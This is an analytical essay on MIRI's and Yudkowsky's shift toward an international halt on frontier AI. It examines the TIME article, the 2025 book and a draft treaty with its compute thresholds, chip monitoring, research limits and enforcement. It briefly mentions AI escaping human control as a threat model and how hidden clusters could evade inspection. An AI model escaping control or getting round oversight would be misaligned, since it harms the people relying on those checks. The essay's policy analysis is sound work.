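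Yudkowsky proposed that states shut down all large GPU clusters and cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI. They would lower the cap over the years as algorithms became more efficient, and track every GPU sold. He considered allowing AIs trained only on biology and not on text from the internet, but he would drop this exception if it complicated the agreement at all.

If a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster, Yudkowsky wanted the countries in it to fear a breach of the moratorium more than a shooting war, and to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He thought nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange. He also wanted the United States to show China that it was trying to prevent a danger to both countries, not seeking an advantage.

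Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that Yudkowsky was asking people to fear a hypothetical danger more than the nuclear war his plan would probably cause. Other critics claimed he had proposed a nuclear first strike.

Yudkowsky replied on Twitter that he had not called for a nuclear first strike. The allies would attack the data centre with conventional weapons, and the nuclear risk was that its owner might retaliate. He still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He thought the allies should announce well in advance what they would bomb, because a government that expected them to back down might build the data centre anyway. The Vice headline was closer to what he wrote than the talk of first strikes was, since his article did say that preventing extinction by AI should take priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange.

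Critics said he was calling for violence. He replied that every law and treaty ultimately rests on force, and that he had wanted to be honest about what enforcing this one would require. He distinguished lawful force by states from violence by individuals, which he opposed.

Yudkowsky accepted that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them, and that an alliance willing to bomb non-members would be extraordinary. He cited Israel's 1981 destruction of Iraq's Osirak reactor as a precedent. A commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* thought Israel had been right to attack, but pointed out that the raid was unlawful and no treaty had authorised it. The commenter knew of no treaty that allows force against a non-member unless that country attacks a member first.

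Yudkowsky said the plan would be impossible if every country had to join voluntarily. Because a coalition could use force against the rest, the plan needed only enough powerful states to join, a possibility he had overlooked when he classified strategies in 2008. The plan also fits the exception he made in the 2021 chat for governments willing to go to war over AGI, so he could recommend it without giving up his claim that less determined governments would fail.

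One reader of the *TIME* article thought the plan was worth the risk for somebody who, like Yudkowsky, put the chance of doom above 99%, but insane for anyone who put it below 20%. But whether the plan is worth the risk also depends on how likely the ban is to work. Suppose, for illustration, that enforcing it adds five percentage points to the chance of a nuclear war that kills half of humanity, an expected loss of 2.5% of the people alive. If the ban has a 50% chance of preventing extinction by AI, it saves more lives in expectation than it takes when the risk of extinction is above 5%. If it has only a 10% chance of working, the risk must be above 25%. So a person who takes the danger seriously could still reject the ban if they expect governments to botch it.

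*Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough* also described the problem differently from the 2021 chat, in which Yudkowsky had blamed "technical difficulties". He now wrote that many AI researchers expected a catastrophe but kept working because others would continue if they quit. He said the rest of humanity should help the industry solve its "collective action problem".

He still didn't expect humanity to do so. He explained on Twitter that he had spent twenty years trying to provide other options because he didn't think people would really have this last resort, and that he expected everyone to die. The host of the podcast Bankless had asked him about having given up hope but not the fight, in a follow-up to their interview a few weeks before the article. "I mean, what else is there to do?" he answered, according to the *Transcript*.

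### MIRI's reasons for changing course

MIRI shifted its strategy during 2023 and explained the change in January 2024. Its main aim was now an agreement among major governments to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. The halt would last until people understood such systems far better and could keep them away from malicious or careless users. Public communication in support of this aim was the second priority, and research would probably be the third. If governments weren't ready for a halt, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal powers and technical means to stop a dangerous project or the whole field if they later decided to.

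MIRI gave two reasons for calling for a halt. First, it had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of its researchers, the median estimate was nine years until AGI. Second, the public and policymakers had responded to warnings about extinction more sensibly than MIRI expected.

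As evidence of this response, MIRI cited public warnings by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the statement on extinction risk that the heads of three leading laboratories had signed, and the reaction to Yudkowsky's own article, which was *TIME*'s most visited page for a week. Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened a US Senate forum on AI by asking participants for their probability of doom. MIRI said that at the start of the year it would not have predicted this much interest.

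These were surprises, but they show attention more than willingness to accept the sacrifices a halt would require. People visit a web page for many reasons, and a senator who asks about doom may not want to close data centres. During a discussion about whether people would find the article alienating, one reader sent it to four friends outside the field. One of them couldn't see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but thought it made sense to slow down because experts took the danger seriously. Another found the article overwrought and supported safeguards, which is far from supporting a worldwide moratorium with airstrikes.

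MIRI wrote that policy efforts like this seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to succeed. It did not estimate the chance of success as a percentage.

Lisa Thiergart of MIRI wrote in a footnote that she disagreed with the change. She thought MIRI could do more good in the medium and long term through research, including experiments and work on safety standards. She also expected to achieve more by influencing decision-makers at the laboratories and building agreement among researchers than by hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. Her doubts about regulation coming that soon still looked justified nearly three years later, and the heads of the laboratories had at least begun to call for a slower pace, as she might have hoped.

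MIRI also had an answer to Yudkowsky's 2021 question about what a delay was for. He and Soares now believed that humanity should not attempt alignment at its current intelligence. They wanted people to enhance human intelligence first, for example by running detailed simulations of human brains on computers, and to leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. Soares had suggested that this would also make a halt easier to manage, because regulators could judge progress in enhancement more easily than decide when it was safe to resume building AI.

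One reader asked whether people trying to reduce the danger from AI would do better to work directly on simulating brains, but allowed that promoting a halt might still be right for MIRI. This reader thought a pause would probably be short or fragile, so researchers needed to start early to be ready to use it. Another replied that brain simulation was many decades away and dangerous AI perhaps only a few years. If so, brain simulation can't replace a halt, and the halt would have to last for decades.

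By May, MIRI was stating its aim more bluntly. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024) put it under the heading "Shut it Down" and explained that MIRI wanted to convince the major powers to end frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI now also ranked AI governance research above alignment research.

### How far this was a reversal

An organisation can switch from alignment to policy without becoming more hopeful about governments. If it gives alignment a 3% chance of saving the world and policy 1%, it will work on alignment. If its estimate for alignment then falls to 0.5%, policy becomes the better choice, even though the organisation is more pessimistic overall.

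MIRI was more hopeful, saying that the situation looked a little less bleak than it had a year earlier because public discussion had changed.

Yudkowsky put much more weight on the lack of alternatives. Around the end of 2024, a reviewer on LessWrong compared the *TIME* article with his earlier advice to Demaree and his 2021 remark about a telepathic hivemind. Yudkowsky replied that the reviewer had misunderstood him. He said he had been arguing against people who believed there was no doom because policy would solve the problem, and that he was still not very optimistic about policy. "There is just nothing else left," he wrote. The reviewer pointed out that Demaree had claimed only a better than even chance, which is well short of claiming there was no doom.

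Yudkowsky's forecast of what governments would do was much the same, but his advice had changed a great deal. In 2021 he saw no use in a short delay and warned that public fear would probably backfire. Less than two years later, he told readers of *TIME* that their children would die and called for a halt. His advice changed partly because this halt would be indefinite, which avoided his objection to delays of a few months. He also knew by then that some people outside the industry reacted sensibly when they heard about the danger, which he said in the article had given him "a tiny flash of hope".

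Several critics thought MIRI should have changed course much earlier. Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong participant, recalled in 2025 that he had been arguing since 2004 against MIRI's plan to build a friendly AI itself. He thought a small team would face safety problems it couldn't see. He and others had suggested delaying AI and finding ways to produce more geniuses instead. One critic said the old plan would have been easier to forgive if MIRI had declared at the time that nobody should build AGI, but could find no such declaration from before its change of strategy. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought MIRI could have called for a moratorium without giving up alignment research, since a press release takes little time.

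In MIRI's defence, far fewer people might have listened before ChatGPT, so the good reception in 2023 doesn't show that a campaign in 2015 would have succeeded. But MIRI said it had mostly spent its time on research and on talking to technical audiences, so it had little direct experience of how other people would react. A modest attempt to talk to officials and the public would have tested its pessimism years earlier, though it might also have attracted the kind of interest in AGI that Yudkowsky feared.

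### The book and the draft treaty

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title refers to superintelligence built with anything like present methods and understanding, and the book calls for an international ban on building it. It suggests, as a cautious limit, that nobody should own more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring. It also argues that people should not be free to publish research on more powerful and efficient AI techniques.

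Yudkowsky told the *New York Times* that he would call the book a success if it helped bring about an effective treaty to shut AI down. Anything less would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death", according to The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*. He thought OpenAI's management was noticeably worse than the rest of the industry and some of Anthropic's employees were noticeably better, but he wanted the law to treat them all alike. His 2021 preface, however, had encouraged people to join Demis Hassabis or another leader who would rather not destroy the world.

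The Decoder concluded that Yudkowsky's position left no middle ground and made safety tests and research into how models work meaningless. That conclusion goes further than his remark about consolation prizes, which was about how he would judge the book. But he had used a similar standard in 2021, when he dismissed confined AI systems because they couldn't save the world by themselves. People who apply that standard to governance can overlook modest laws that prepare the way for stronger ones. MIRI's off switch is a partial measure of this kind, so the institute has been more flexible than his remarks suggest.

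Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run a company that aims to automate work with AI, criticised the book's evidence for the claim in its title. They had a commercial reason to object, but the claim is very strong. If it is wrong, the case for accepting a risk of war is considerably weaker, even if governments are willing to sign a treaty.

A critic of the *TIME* article had complained that Yudkowsky should have worked out a detailed proposal with policy experts before appealing to millions of readers. MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a full draft treaty in November 2025. At the end of 2024, MIRI had enough reserves for about two years (MIRI, 2024). When it raised money a year later, it could offer donors little evidence about how its next projects would go, because it planned to try things it had never done (MIRI, 2025). The book was its best example of succeeding at something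 new.

In May 2026, MIRI's *Summary* of the draft treaty described the race to superintelligence as "a coordination problem". The anonymous participant had told Yudkowsky something similar in 2021, when Yudkowsky insisted that the problem was technical. The two views are compatible, since MIRI also says that researchers need time to learn how to design such systems safely. But MIRI now says that the international community knows how to solve this kind of coordination problem, and points to the agreements that limited the spread of nuclear weapons.

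MIRI answered the objection that governments lack the political will for a halt by saying that policies often lack it until they suddenly gain it. A crisis or near miss, a surge of public support, or better-informed policymakers might lead to rapid action. These things do happen, but the same argument applies to every unpopular policy, including those that never pass, so it doesn't help estimate how likely a halt is.

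MIRI did not expect governments to adopt the draft all at once. It suggested that the United States and China start by promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and by tracking chips and research at home. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials, share information about their most capable systems, and notify each other before major training runs. After that, they would negotiate limits that each side could verify and turn those limits into a treaty that other countries could join.

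The Hugging Face attack two months later was broadly the kind of crisis MIRI had in mind, and the incident channel the United States and China agreed on in September resembles one of the early steps on its list. However, the two governments have not publicly agreed to give notice of training runs.

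## How the proposed halt would work, measured against the objections of 2021

Under MIRI's example agreement, the United States and China would stop everyone, themselves included, from training more capable general AI systems, and each would send inspectors into the other's data centres to check compliance. This would require much more of them than notice of training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan in fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. Its four authors, all members of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, expect real negotiators to divide the text among several agreements, and they call many of its numbers guesses. They republished it under the same title in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference in July 2026 (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026).

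### The alternatives MIRI's team considered

Six months before the agreement came out, Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, had compared four courses the world might take. (This is Peter Barnett of MIRI, not the Barnett who criticised its book.) In the course they favour, Off Switch and Halt, governments build the off switch that MIRI had called for in 2024, then use it for a halt that could last decades. In a US National Project, the American government races to superintelligence and uses it to shut down every rival. Light-Touch is roughly the world of 2025, in which private companies develop AI with little interference. Under Threat of Sabotage, each great power keeps the other's AI weak by threatening to wreck any project that gets too far, without any agreement to stop.

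Barnett and Scher rated the danger of each course in four respects:

| Course | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or bad values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The people who made the table already supported the course they were rating, and their low rating for the risk of war depends on a condition the table leaves out. The later agreement allows its members to attack a country's data centres as a last resort, so the risk of war would be low only if nearly every strong country had joined.

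The US National Project amounts to a pivotal act by a state. Barnett and Scher think it would align its superintelligence only "miraculously", which is close to what Yudkowsky said about a leading laboratory in 2021. Threat of Sabotage resembles the exception he made for governments willing to go to war. It works only while each government can see what its rival is doing and sabotage the rival's project in time. Barnett and Scher suspect this would require so much cooperation that the result would look like an off switch anyway.

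Barnett and Scher also expect that one course could lead to another. For example, the leaders of a national project might become alarmed by their own system, stop work and propose a halt. In 2025 most governments saw no need for a halt, so Barnett and Scher asked mainly for the off switch.

### Who would join and who would decide

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could admit other powerful states later. The council would act only by consensus, so either government could block any decision. A technical body under a director-general would keep the registers and write the detailed rules, which either government could also veto. American and Chinese intelligence agencies would do much of the checking, and the technical body would share everything it learned with both countries.

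Other countries would have a practical reason to join, because members could buy AI chips and keep running existing AI models under supervision, while non-members would normally get neither chips nor the machines that make them. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could hardly sign alongside China. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan accept inspections without signing, as it already does under the nuclear non-proliferation rules.

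### Limits on training

The agreement would regulate training by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual calculations, it uses. Anyone could train a model using fewer than 10²² FLOP without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would have to submit their code and data for review beforehand, use only methods on an approved list, and wait for written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Training above 10²⁴ would be illegal, though the technical body could make exceptions for safety tests, self-driving cars, medicine and other work it considered safe.

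The ban's limit on training compute is below the frontier of 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. People could keep using these models, since many are free to download and nobody can recall them. But the ban would limit further training of any existing model to 10²³ FLOP.

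The team would rather limit a system's abilities than the computing used to train it, but it chose to limit computing because nobody can reliably predict those abilities before training. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives another reason for caution: algorithms will improve before any agreement takes effect, so a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would then be more capable than one trained with the same amount today.

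### How the chip limits reduce the number of builders

Governments can enforce limits on training only if they know where the chips are. Under the proposal, anyone could keep up to 16 H100s (a leading AI chip of 2023), or the equivalent in other chips, without monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Larger clusters would have to be in declared facilities, but their owners could keep them and use them remotely. Governments would register these clusters within 120 days, update the register every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

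Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Such monitoring is feasible because few companies can make the most advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the advanced processors, and ASML is still the only maker of the lithography machines that Shulman and Yudkowsky discussed in 2021. Inspectors would also have to cover China's smaller, separate supply chain.

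Inspectors in the data centres would have to tell training from inference (running a finished model). They could use cameras, power measurements, and spot checks that repeat a declared computation to see whether it gives the declared result. They could also limit the connections between chips. With 2025 methods, chips have to exchange far more data to train a model than to run one, so a data centre with slow connections could be used to run models but could hardly be used to train a new one. If the inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

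Scher and colleagues calculated how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the legal limit, assuming H100s running at half their top speed for this kind of task. The third column below extends their calculation to 10²⁷ FLOP, an illustrative figure for a dangerous system.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP | How easy it is to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 4 months | Easy |
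| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 years | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | 320 years | Probably hard |
| 16 | 2 years | 2,000 years | Hard |

If a dangerous system takes 10²⁷ FLOP, only a group with about 10,000 chips or more could train one within a few years. Clusters that large are the easiest to detect from satellite images, electricity records and suppliers' accounts. The limits would therefore take the ability to build a dangerous system away from nearly everyone, including people who would never agree to hold back. Under the restraint formula, cutting the number of groups able to build one from twenty to two raises the chance that all hold back from 0.12 to 0.81, even if each group's own chance of holding back stays at 0.9.

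The team's timetable fits this logic, since monitors would reach the largest clusters on the first day and those above 1,000 chips by the tenth. But governments would have 120 days under the agreement to register every cluster above 16 chips, while an appendix allows two years to find the smallest. This contradiction would do little harm as long as small clusters are too slow to matter.

### Limits on research

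Limits on chips alone would become less effective as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Sometimes it falls much faster. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the requirement by a factor of about seven.

The agreement would therefore restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on the design and manufacture of better AI chips. The technical body would ban the most dangerous work and monitor the rest. Researchers could still develop AI for particular uses, such as diagnosing disease or finding new materials.

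To enforce this, the two governments would interview AI researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in some organisations. The team estimates that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to frontier work. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, so the governments could have many more people to watch if the rules covered everyone who might make a discovery.

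The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even in private. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this is compatible with free speech. The government sued a magazine in 1979 but dropped the case.

### Catching and stopping violations

Any member could ask for a challenge inspection of a suspected site, and the host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the council's decision. But the council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so as long as the United States and China are its only members, either could block an inspection of its own territory. By contrast, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the team's model for this article, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it.

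The agreement partly makes up for this with other sources of information. Members promise not to interfere with one another's satellites and other remote surveillance, and they offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A blocked inspection would itself arouse suspicion, but suspicion is much less useful than knowledge when the next step may be an attack.

If diplomacy and sanctions failed, a member could take what the agreement calls Protective Actions against anyone developing superintelligence, member or not. These range from sabotage by hacking to the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. The attacker would have to say publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop, and it could not keep territory or try to change the government. Other members would promise not to retaliate, but countries outside the agreement would not be bound by that promise, so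 the risk Yudkowsky accepted in *TIME* would remain.

A member could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it then began dangerous work, it would face the same Protective Actions as any other country.

The director-general could immediately change the training thresholds, the permitted cluster size or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The council could amend the agreement by consensus, without a vote of the other members, and would hold a review conference every three years.

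### The objections of 2021

In the chat, Yudkowsky objected to weaker measures than this agreement, such as promises between laboratories or a public scare. The table compares each objection with what the agreement provides.

| Objection in 2021 | What the agreement provides | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Other groups will soon follow the leader | Worldwide limits on chips, training and research | Answered while dangerous training needs thousands of chips |
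| Somebody will steal the code and run it | No new frontier models to steal, and monitors in every large data centre | Answered for training code, left standing for finished models |
| States are unwilling to do enough | Chips for members, and sanctions or force against others | Answered for weaker states, assumed away for the United States and China |
| A delay has no purpose | A halt with no end date | Answered if people can use the time |
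| Governments will start their own projects | A ban that covers governments, with mutual inspection | Left standing until both powers have signed |
| There is no path to victory | Stages that end in safe superintelligence | Left standing for the last stages |

#### Many followers

Scher and colleagues accept much of Yudkowsky's argument about small coalitions. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they think the next group would probably catch up in a couple of years. These estimates are within Yudkowsky's range of three months to two years. The team concludes that the halt has to cover the whole world, and relies on chips because they make worldwide enforcement possible. Yudkowsky had argued in 2008 that building a dangerous AI would take only knowledge,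 which inspectors cannot count.

#### Stolen code

The French companies in Yudkowsky's example would need a large data centre to train a system from stolen code, and under the agreement inspectors would be there. If the halt began early enough, there would also be no AGI code to steal.

Someone who steals a finished model doesn't have to train one. The agreement concentrates on training because, in August 2025, its authors thought existing models were probably too weak to help much in creating a superintelligence. They warned that once models could do substantial AI research, governments would have to control how people used them, which would require much more intrusive monitoring. Companies have since built stronger models, so this part of the answer is weaker now.

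#### Unwilling states

The agreement gives most countries good reasons to cooperate. A small country that refused would lose access to AI chips and face the world's two strongest powers acting together. But neither of those powers could force the other to join without risking a nuclear war. The proposal assumes that both governments will have become frightened enough to agree, and states that neither was in mid-2025. It is useful as a plan for what they should do at that point, but it wouldn't cause the fear it depends on.

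They also recognise that a member might later withdraw. North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions. As a safeguard, American and Chinese officials could install switches that would let each side permanently disable the other's clusters. This would make withdrawal much less attractive, but both sides would need to trust that nobody would use them in an ordinary dispute.

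#### Delay without purpose

Unlike the short delays discussed in 2021, the proposed halt has no end date, so it leaves time for solutions that take decades. Its value still depends on what people do with that time.

#### National projects

Yudkowsky feared that frightened officials would try to get AGI first. The agreement forbids governments to do so, but officials could still turn to a national project while preparing for the halt. To prepare, they would locate the chips, protect the laboratories from spies and learn which projects were ahead, all of which would also help them race. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that much of the same research would help with both a halt and a national project. They also ask how to concentrate more AI development in the United States, where one government could halt it, but warn that some ways of doing so might speed up development.

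Once governments had signed, the main worry would be secret military work. The agreement allows less physical access to sensitive sites, because armed forces won't want foreign inspectors in their data centres. A government that meant to cheat would probably do it at one of these sites.

#### No path to victory

MIRI suggested fairly concrete early steps to the United States and China. Once the halt was in place, governments would solve the outstanding problems and then build superintelligence safely. But the team says little about that last stage except that the world will put the solutions into practice, and Barnett and Scher had listed "not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks of the halt.

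### What the authors concede

Scher and colleagues believe their scheme would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it "today". They expect better algorithms and new ways of developing AI to weaken it, and they say the political will to adopt it does not exist.

They wrote this in November 2025, and Scher and colleagues repeated it in the proceedings eight months later. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, it had roughly halved by then, making the scheme harder to enforce. In its summary of the agreement, MIRI also says that the coalition's task will probably be easier the sooner it starts.

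The authors also admit that they may have been too permissive. If governments destroyed the existing chips and closed the factories, a country that broke the agreement might need ten years or more to rebuild them, which would give others time to intervene. A country that still had its chips could start training almost at once. The authors would let countries keep the chips because people benefit from existing AI, and because they think inspectors can monitor the chips well enough.

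### Hidden clusters and better algorithms

A determined state could hide some chips. The team estimates that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by late 2025. A secret site with just 100,000 of them could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in four months. The team replies that a site of that size needs as much electricity as a small city and leaves many traces, including the memories of the people who built it. If the chips were spread over a hundred sites, each site would be harder to find, but training one large model on all of them would be difficult. To keep this difficult, the agreement also restricts research on training across many sites.

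Smaller hidden clusters matter more as algorithms improve. Let C be the number of operations that a dangerous system needs today, and let r be the factor by which this falls each year. An unmonitored set of 16 H100s can perform 10²⁴ operations in two years. The number of years before such a set could train a dangerous system in that time is

T = ln(C / 10²⁴) / ln(r)

If C is 10²⁷ and r stays at 3, T is about six years. If restrictions on research cut r to 1.5, T rises to 17 years, and if they cut it to 1.2, T rises to 38 years. A halt that lasts for decades therefore depends at least as much on the research rules as on the chip rules, even though research is much harder to inspect than chips.

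Nobody knows the value of C, and critics disagree about whether the limits are too strict or too loose. One critic calculated that 16 H100s would need nearly 2,000 years to repeat the largest training run of 2025, and suggested allowing 64. He assumed that algorithms would become only ten times more efficient over a fifty-year ban. A member of the team replied that algorithms had improved more than tenfold in the past fifty years.

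Another commenter, responding to MIRI's explanation of the thresholds, thought superintelligence might need only 10²⁰ FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in 27 hours. No inspector could prevent that, so this commenter wanted a plan that didn't depend on enforcing such a limit. Even then, the agreement would make it less likely that anyone would discover the method. But once somebody published it, an enormous number of people could build superintelligence, and Yudkowsky's 2008 argument would apply again.

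### Who decides what researchers may study

Under the agreement, a committee would decide which research is too dangerous. When a sympathetic reader asked how it would make that decision, a member of the team admitted that they had no good answer yet. If the committee defines dangerous research narrowly, a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop a new kind of AI that the definition doesn't cover, but a broad definition could stop harmless work.

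The proposed halt could also slow alignment research. One critic, who supported some kind of international agreement, argued that researchers need capable models as well as time, because they can learn more by experimenting on these models and can use them to help with the work. He would let developers keep building stronger systems, slowly and under international control, as long as people could still contain them.

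A defender of the halt answered that alignment researchers could ask the council for more computing power. The agreement does allow the technical body to authorise training above the limit. But both governments would have to accept each exception, and either might suspect the other of using safety as an excuse.

The deeper disagreement is about whether an AI can be capable enough to help with alignment and still safe enough to trust. Scher and colleagues suspect that an early AGI would be too weak to solve the hard problems quickly, while a stronger one would be too dangerous to trust. Yudkowsky said much the same to the participant who proposed using only AI whose work people could check. The critic thinks there is probably a useful range between the two. If he is right, stopping at 10²⁴ FLOP gives up some of the best tools for ending the halt.

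### Who would hold the power

The halt would give two governments control over a technology that people around the world use. Countries outside the council could attend its meetings by invitation and suggest amendments, but not vote. One of the two governments is a one-party state, and either could misuse powers to monitor researchers and inspect private data centres.

The team answers that the world is already heading towards something worse. If a company builds an aligned superintelligence, they expect between one and ten people to control it. That is a good argument against letting the race continue, but it doesn't show that the agreement has enough safeguards. The team suggests some, including narrow legal powers and publicity. Barnett and Scher rated the risk of lasting tyranny under a halt as medium.

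Another critic doubted that any superpower would permanently give up so much power. The agreement would take less from the two leading powers than this implies, since each would keep a veto and its own intelligence services. Their larger loss would be in progress. American companies would give up their technological lead, which the proposal lists among its drawbacks.

### How the halt would end

The authors suggest that governments should lift the restrictions only when alignment researchers have a years-long record of success and experts agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. They also suggest requiring strong controls on misuse and a single development project that the whole world could monitor. The agreement itself sets no test that would oblige the council to end the halt. Ending it takes consensus, so either the United States or China could keep it in force indefinitely.

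Supporters of a slower, controlled build-up consider this lack of an exit plan a serious fault. One of them reported that similar agreements often broke down in war games. A supporter of the halt replied that the council could judge the evidence when it appeared, and that people in 2025 knew too little to be more specific. This is a reasonable defence of leaving out the technical details, but it doesn't address the risk that the agreement will collapse before the evidence appears.

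An illustrative calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that in each year of the halt there is a chance h that researchers find a solution and a separate chance b that the agreement breaks down. Then

chance that the solution comes in time = h / (h + b − h × b)

If h and b are both 5%, the chance is about 51%. If better enforcement cuts b to 2%, the chance rises to about 72%. If b stays at 5% but h is only 1%, the chance is 17%. Both sides could accept the formula and still disagree about what to do, because MIRI's critics hope to raise h by working with more capable AI, while MIRI's team thinks such systems might end the experiment by escaping control.

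### What people would do with the time

MIRI says the halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues are less definite. They say governments should prepare for a long halt because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They think a five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially but might also be too short.

They list alignment research as the first task. They also want governments to use the time to work out how to deal with mass unemployment, prevent criminals and terrorists from misusing AI, and keep whoever controls a superintelligence from dominating everyone else. These problems would take years of work even if somebody solved alignment tomorrow, so the halt could be useful even to people who think alignment is easy.

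Yudkowsky and Soares want people to enhance human intelligence before anyone tries to align a superintelligence, but the agreement gives enhancement no role. It doesn't fund such work or make it a condition for ending the halt. This may help the agreement politically, since a government could support a halt without supporting genetic changes to children or simulations of human brains.

The agreement might even hinder efforts to simulate a human brain. The proposal lists connectomics, the mapping of connections between brain cells, among the fields that the council may need to restrict in case it leads to a new kind of AI. Anyone who wanted to simulate a human brain in detail would probably need such a map, and then a large cluster of monitored chips to run the simulation. The technical body could grant an exception, but its inspectors would first have to decide whether a simulated person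 who thinks faster than any human counts as an enhanced human or as the kind of machine they are there to prevent.
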